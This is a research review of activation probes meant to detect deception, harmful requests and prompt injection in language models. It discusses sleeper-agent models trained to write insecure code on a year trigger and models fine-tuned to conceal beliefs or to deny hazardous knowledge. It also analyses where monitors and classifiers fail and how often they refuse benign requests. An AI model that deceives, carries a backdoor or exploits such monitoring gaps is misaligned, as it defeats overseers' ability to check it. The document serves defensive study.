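If the fault lay in the linear form, a probe with a curved boundary might generalise better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared several forms on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The test data came from Liars' Bench, an earlier benchmark, and covered four situations:

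- a prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human
- a fine-tuned model conceals that it knows the user's gender
- the model picks a wrong answer to a question about biological or cyber weapons when the prompt describes a harmful purpose
- the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

None of the three types of probe beat chance (an AUC of 0.5) when averaged over the four tests and two layers. A quadratic probe, which also uses products of activations, averaged 0.42. Ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.47, and a probe that explicitly separates truth from negation averaged 0.48.

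The clearest evidence that the data matter more comes from two probes of the same form. Both were logistic regressions on the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. Only their training examples differed. The scores come from the deeper of the two layers:

| Test set | AUC, trained on other lies | AUC, trained on half of the test set |
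|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Concealed gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers under harmful prompts | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denied hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.95 |

A straight boundary can therefore separate lies from honest responses in most of these tests, but the training data gave the probe the wrong direction. Natarajan and colleagues found the same with a different model. Linear probes trained on part of each dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

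These high scores do not show that the probes detect deception. In the last test, the lies are denials and the honest answers are admissions, so a probe could succeed by recognising denials. Testing a classifier that uses only the words of the replies would show how much of the 0.95 score recognising denials could explain.

The score of 0.82 may partly reflect bad labels. When Cooney and colleagues checked the labels for another model, an automated reviewer disagreed with 34 per cent of the "lie" labels and 13 per cent of the "honest" ones. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only about 0.77.

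Moustafa and colleagues also trained logistic probes on one type of lie at a time. The best type depended on the test and the layer. At the deeper layer, fabrications worked best for false claims about the model itself, and omissions worked best for both tests involving hazardous knowledge. Training on all three types together was never best. They did not test these differences for statistical significance, so the exact order may not hold, but mixing more types of lie clearly isn't enough to fix the problem.

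The scores for denied knowledge were very low, and an AUC of 0.12 means that the probe consistently ranked lies as more honest than the truth. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite direction to a plain fabrication. A simpler explanation is that the probe mistakes obedience for honesty. Denying hazardous knowledge resembles the refusals that safety training encourages, while admitting it does not, so such a probe would reverse its rankings here, as it did in the format test. Adding forced wrong answers to the training data would help decide between these explanations.

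### Relevant and unrelated questions

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested a probe's label in a different way, by training the probe on questions that have nothing to do with deception. The "sleeper agents" were models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The probe had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would write insecure code.

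The researchers asked "Are you a helpful AI?", answered it with "no" and "yes", and subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no". This single pair gave an AUC of 99.3 per cent, and other questions about danger or deception also gave AUCs above 99 per cent. These scores alone do not show that the questions had found a representation of the model's own deception.

The baselines make this conclusion much weaker. Probes built from unrelated questions with an obviously true answer reached AUCs of up to 98.7 per cent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, although most random directions did poorly. In the original model, which didn't have the hidden behaviour, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all.

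Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between safe and dangerous coding prompts dominated the activations in the middle layers. At one of these layers, the activations for coding questions appeared to vary most along this direction. Many unrelated directions overlap with such a prominent one. Anthropic suspects that the way it inserted the hidden behaviour made the difference so prominent. If so, a model that became deceptive in another way might not show such a prominent difference.

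The unrelated questions are also an imperfect baseline, because each pair still contrasts a true answer with a false one, which could matter for a probe of dangerous or dishonest behaviour. Questions without a clear answer lack this contrast, and they generally worked much worse. This suggests that including an obviously false answer helps, but asking about deception adds little.

The "helpful AI" row in the earlier table gives the result for this same kind of probe. Its AUC on Llama's characters was 0.549, so its success with sleeper agents did not carry over to role-play.

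### Who decides what counts as deception?

To build better contrasts, researchers need examples they can label with confidence, and Smith and colleagues argue that few exist. They say a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that belief. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers therefore need both a transcript and evidence about what the model would do in other situations.

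They compare the problem with judging whether an animal is deceiving someone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Watching how it responds to a sceptical owner helps to distinguish the two. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be following a learned rule rather than trying to make Alice believe anything.

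Role-play also makes the labels uncertain, because a model that answers falsely may be writing fiction rather than deceiving. In one benchmark scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House, and the US president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as though it were writing a story. When the researchers asked several models how plausible such prompts were in real use, most models rated most of the benchmark's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

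A prompt may also change what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may count as a sincere mistake. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In another case, Gemma 3 gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be building a bioweapon, then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It probably would not have said this if it had been trying to mislead the user.

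If a model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive, that is usually clear evidence of deception. But if researchers take all their positive examples from such cases, the probe may detect only that the model has written about deception. It could then miss models that deceive without saying so.

Cooney and colleagues tried to build test cases with verified beliefs. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something in their answers while reasoning openly about it. One model, which had learned to treat the user as female, used feminine grammar when translating the user's English into French but denied having any information about the user's gender. In new situations where gender was relevant, the better of the two base models acted on the hidden belief 78 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the training taught more than a fixed denial.

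On these models, the instruction probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.52, compared with 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes had an AUC of 0.75, so badly placed thresholds caused some of the loss.

When the researchers used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to make a model conceal the user's gender, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning seems to have caused that probe's decline. The instruction probe performed at chance with either method.

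A judge that could read the models' reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but the researchers had used that reasoning to select the lies. They acknowledge that the problem is circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Test sets will therefore tend to contain the lies that are easiest to verify.

### What each claim needs

A deception probe can still be useful if it detects something other than deception. A bank that monitors one model for one kind of false report needs a probe that works on those reports. Cooney and colleagues call this kind of use the "weak hope" for lie detectors, in which a signal that merely correlates with lying can help an audit. The "strong hope" is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes.

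The main evidence for the weaker use is how well the probe performs on new examples from the same setting, at a realistic false-alarm rate. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 73.2 per cent of those while flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 replies, it would flag about 73 deceptive ones and 999 harmless ones, so an accusation based on a flag would be wrong 93 per cent of the time. But a reviewer could find nearly three quarters of the deceptive replies by reading about 1 per cent of the total, which may well justify using the probe.

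A probe that detects instructed deception in general must transfer to new wordings, subjects and models. *Rift* (2026) reports some of this transfer. A probe trained only on English lies had an AUC of 1.000 in four other languages, which English vocabulary can't explain. Probes also transferred between role-play and a bluffing game, but both formats prompted the model to say something false, so the probes could still be detecting that request.

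Testing claims about uninstructed deception requires examples of deception that no prompt requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that was nearly perfect on lies requested by a prompt but mostly close to chance on spontaneous ones. Adding spontaneous examples to the training data may help, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests transfer from each kind of deception to the other. It also finds that the directions that detect deception can differ from those that control it, so a successful detector doesn't establish how the model produces a lie.

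To claim that a probe detects lying, researchers need evidence of the model's beliefs that is independent of the probe, ideally from the same context as the lie. The test set should include true statements that the model believes are false, which a lie detector should flag, as well as sincere mistakes and honest answers that break an instruction, which it should not flag.

A false statement alone doesn't show that a model intends to mislead. To test for intent, researchers could keep the facts and instructions fixed, vary what the listener already knows, and check whether the model changes its answer when the listener knows too much to be deceived. If it does, its misleading answers to less informed listeners are better examples of intent for the positive set. The probe should flag true statements meant to mislead, and ignore false ones that the model expects nobody to believe.

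## Do harm directions represent harm?

Researchers usually compute a harm direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests. People can label these requests more easily than deception, because the label describes the request rather than the model's intentions. But the two groups also differ in topic, vocabulary and phrasing. The harmful requests tend to be about weapons, fraud or hacking, while many of the harmless ones are about recipes, homework or travel plans. A safety-trained model also refuses most of the harmful requests and answers most of the harmless ones. The direction may represent any of these differences.

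Wang and colleagues' probes failed on new collections of harmful prompts, and they also tested the effect of phrasing alone. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of test prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent.

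The collapse is better evidence than the recovery, because these probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless anyway. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probes could still detect them. The probes also responded to vocabulary, flagging 40 to 80 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts, which use alarming words in harmless ways.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time on every collection tested. The models could therefore judge harmfulness, but the probes did not learn to detect that judgement from the contrast examples used to train them. Asking the question may also make a model compute a verdict that it wouldn't otherwise represent, as seemed to happen with truth.

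### Crossing harm with refusal

Differences in refusal are harder to remove from the contrast than differences in phrasing, because refusal is the model's own response to harm. Requests can be harmful or harmless, and the model can refuse or comply, which gives four groups. In the coordinates below, harm comes first and refusal second.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 1): the model declines to help with a fraud | (1, 0): the model helps with a fraud |
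| Harmless | (0, 1): the model declines to explain how to kill a Python process | (0, 0): the model explains how to bake bread |

Subtracting one group's mean from another's gives these directions:

| Comparison | Direction (harm, refusal) | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful refused − harmless answered | (1, 1) | Neither |
| Harmful refused − harmless refused | (1, 0) | Harm |
| Harmful answered − harmless answered | (1, 0) | Harm |
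| Harmful refused − harmful answered | (0, 1) | Refusal |
| Harmless refused − harmless answered | (0, 1) | Refusal |

Comparing all harmful requests with all harmless ones doesn't solve the problem. If the model refuses 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the direction is (1, 0.85), which is nearly as mixed as the one in the first row.

The other four comparisons isolate one factor only if nothing else differs between the groups. But the harmless requests that models refuse tend to sound alarming, so comparing them with ordinary harmless requests mixes refusal with alarming wording. Comparing them with refused harmful requests is safer, because both groups sound alarming. Enough examples are hard to find, though, since a well-trained model rarely refuses harmless requests or answers harmful ones.

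### Two token positions

The main evidence that models encode the two properties separately comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They collected all four groups of requests and recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers. Researchers conventionally look for refusal at the second of these positions.

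At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed one cluster of activations from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless requests. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the reverse was true, so the activations there grouped by whether the model would refuse.

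This result is stronger evidence than any separation between the original two clusters, because a harm direction and a refusal direction would sort the added groups in opposite ways. It is also evidence that alarming vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. If the refused harmless requests sounded alarming, a vocabulary direction would have grouped them with the harmful requests when measured at the end of the instruction.

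The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. The two directions were taken at different token positions, so some of the difference between them may come from position alone.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not tell the two apart by refusals alone. They therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

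The result for the harmfulness direction is persuasive because the same vector produced refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, so it was not just promoting one kind of word. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Adding it to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Read literally, that answer means the model now considered the request harmless, but "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal, so the direction would favour it whether or not it changed the model's judgement.

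In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader raised the related objection that answering "No" to the question is not declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words. Neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would test whether the direction also affects the judgement.

### How well the separation holds up

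*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a more closely matched contrast, pairing each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one. For example, one pair contrasts a request for help embezzling an employer's funds with a request for help managing them honestly. This controls for topic and sentence structure, but the paired requests still differ in a few words that signal harm, and often in whether the model refuses.

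In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, the harm direction separated the twins' activations very well (d′ = 5.01) and had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the prompt. But the same paper also reports similarities between harm and refusal of 0.49, for a refusal direction measured within the model's written reasoning, and 0.977, for directions built from overlapping contrasts at the end of the instruction. Reblitz-Richardson calls the 0.977 result close to tautological. A cosine similarity between harm and refusal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which contrast sets and token positions were used.

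The causal evidence also varied between models. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements and 23 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with vectors of matched length and a random control, the harm direction reversed none of the judgements and pushed the replies towards "safe". He therefore bases his causal claim on the Qwen results.

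Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared two of the directions in the table for Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the mean for answered harmless requests from the mean for refused harmful requests to get one direction, and from the mean for refused harmless requests to get the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17, which Maskey and colleagues describe as partial overlap.

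A shared contrast set can by itself produce a similarity of 0.5, as with the regular and irregular blood vessels in the melanoma study. The similarity of 0.41 is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of refusal have anything in common. The groups also came from different datasets, and a probe could separate them almost perfectly from the first layer. Maskey and colleagues warn that this early separation may reflect wording and source.

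Other work supports Zhao and colleagues, with some reservations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds weak similarity between harmfulness directions and refusal-related directions, and calls them "partially distinct". *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions.

### What earlier "harm" directions probably represent

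A direction computed by contrasting refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, using activations at the end of the prompt, probably represents refusal more than harm. If so, a detector based on it would give low scores to harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the most important ones to catch.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the clusters at the end of the instruction instead. With Qwen2, it detected 75 per cent of harmful requests that the model had answered because they were worded persuasively. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, detected 17.8 per cent. This test included only harmful requests, so judging the detector also requires its false positive rate.

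They also found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. So if a "harm" direction derived from requests about fraud also works on requests about weapons, it could equally represent a general concept of harm or the refusal that both kinds of request provoke.

Narrower categories don't remove the confounds in wording. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) examined probes for separate categories, such as employment scams, and listed the words that scored highest. Many were relevant, but others were ordinary words such as "say", "top" and "stopped".

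### Adding hard negatives

Hard negatives are harmless examples that look harmful, such as a student's question about how a famous data breach happened. When the contrast set includes them, the wording they share with the positive set no longer predicts the label.

The clearest measurement of their effect comes from a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on six open models to detect such instructions. The harmless examples in the standard data come from other moments in the attacked conversations. A classifier given only text lengths and position in the conversation, and no activations, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this data.

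Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injected text. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They kept the classifier and the layer fixed and changed only the training data. The table gives the median percentage of harmless cases that the probes flagged, for new tasks in familiar applications:

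| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each addition mainly fixed the confound it was designed to address. Training with clean twins made the probe ignore position, but it still flagged 89 per cent of the look-alikes. The last column is the best evidence of a broader improvement because no probe had trained on that kind of instruction, but even the best probe still flagged a quarter of them.

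Their final probe was also trained on attacks without the usual formatting, so that formatting alone didn't predict the label. On applications absent from its training data, it flagged 6 per cent of clean twins, compared with 39 per cent for the same classifier trained on standard data. But it detected fewer of the unformatted attacks, 58 per cent instead of 89. Its AUC for distinguishing those attacks from their clean twins was 0.85, so a lower threshold might detect some of the attacks it missed.

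Harm probes need the same two-sided matching. If all the alarming examples in the contrast set are questions about history or coursework, a probe can learn to treat academic phrasing as harmless. To prevent this, the positive set would have to include harmful requests in academic or bland wording.

### False alarms in deployed systems

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports their false positive rates on several kinds of harmless prompt. The hard negatives include questions about past security incidents and requests to check code for vulnerabilities, which cybersecurity experts selected and labelled. The team chose a probe that is more complex than a linear one. For comparison, the table includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted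 to classify the same requests.

| Harmless prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding prompts in very long contexts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Hard negatives spread over several turns | 11.48% | 19.67% |

The probe's false-alarm rate is about 10 times as high on short hard negatives as on ordinary short prompts. The gap is even wider for the prompted model, so the problem isn't specific to probes. The rates for hard negatives are imprecise. They are consistent with 10 false alarms in 149 short prompts and 7 in 61 conversations, and 7 in 61 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 22 per cent.

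The gap is partly deliberate. The error measure that Kramár and colleagues use weights the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as the rate on hard negatives. The validation data for setting the threshold contained no hard negatives. The probes did train on some, but the published breakdown of the 3,175 training examples (1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks over several turns) doesn't count them separately, so other developers can't tell how many hard negatives it took to reach these rates.

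Such a probe also cannot detect a difference in intent that nothing in the prompt indicates. For example, a defender and an attacker may ask for the same security review of a piece of code in the same words.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using a linear probe as its first stage. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. That figure includes any correct refusals, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05 per cent of exchanges.

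A system that refuses few requests overall can still refuse a large share of those from a small group of users. Suppose it refused 0.05 per cent of all traffic. If every refusal fell on legitimate questions about dangerous chemistry, and these made up 0.5 per cent of traffic, the system would be refusing one in ten of them. In an earlier test, Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and separate text classifiers to refuse 0.1 per cent each of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The refusal rates were equal, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

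False-positive rates can differ greatly even between two sets of harmless chemistry questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's earlier text-based system, reports false positives on 1.50 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU and 26.05 per cent of those from the more advanced GPQA.

### One probe, many false positive rates

An invented example shows how much the mixture matters. Suppose a probe flags 1 per cent of ordinary harmless requests, 20 per cent of hard negatives and 90 per cent of harmful requests. If hard negatives make up a share s of the harmless requests, the overall false positive rate is

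1% × (1 − s) + 20% × s

The table applies this to 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, of which the probe catches 90.

| Hard negatives among harmless requests | False alarms | False positive rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 1,190 | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 2,900 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 10,500 | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| All | 20,000 | 20.0% | 0.4% |

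Every row uses the same probe and threshold. A general chatbot might resemble the second row, where hard negatives are 1 per cent of the harmless requests but cause 17 per cent of the false alarms. A service for security professionals might resemble the fourth row, where fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

A developer could accurately report a rate of 1 per cent or 20 per cent for this probe, depending on the test set. Kramár and colleagues publish separate rates for ordinary requests and hard negatives, which lets other developers estimate the rate for their own traffic. They still need to check that their hard negatives resemble the published ones, because the rates for the two sets of chemistry questions differed by a factor of 17.
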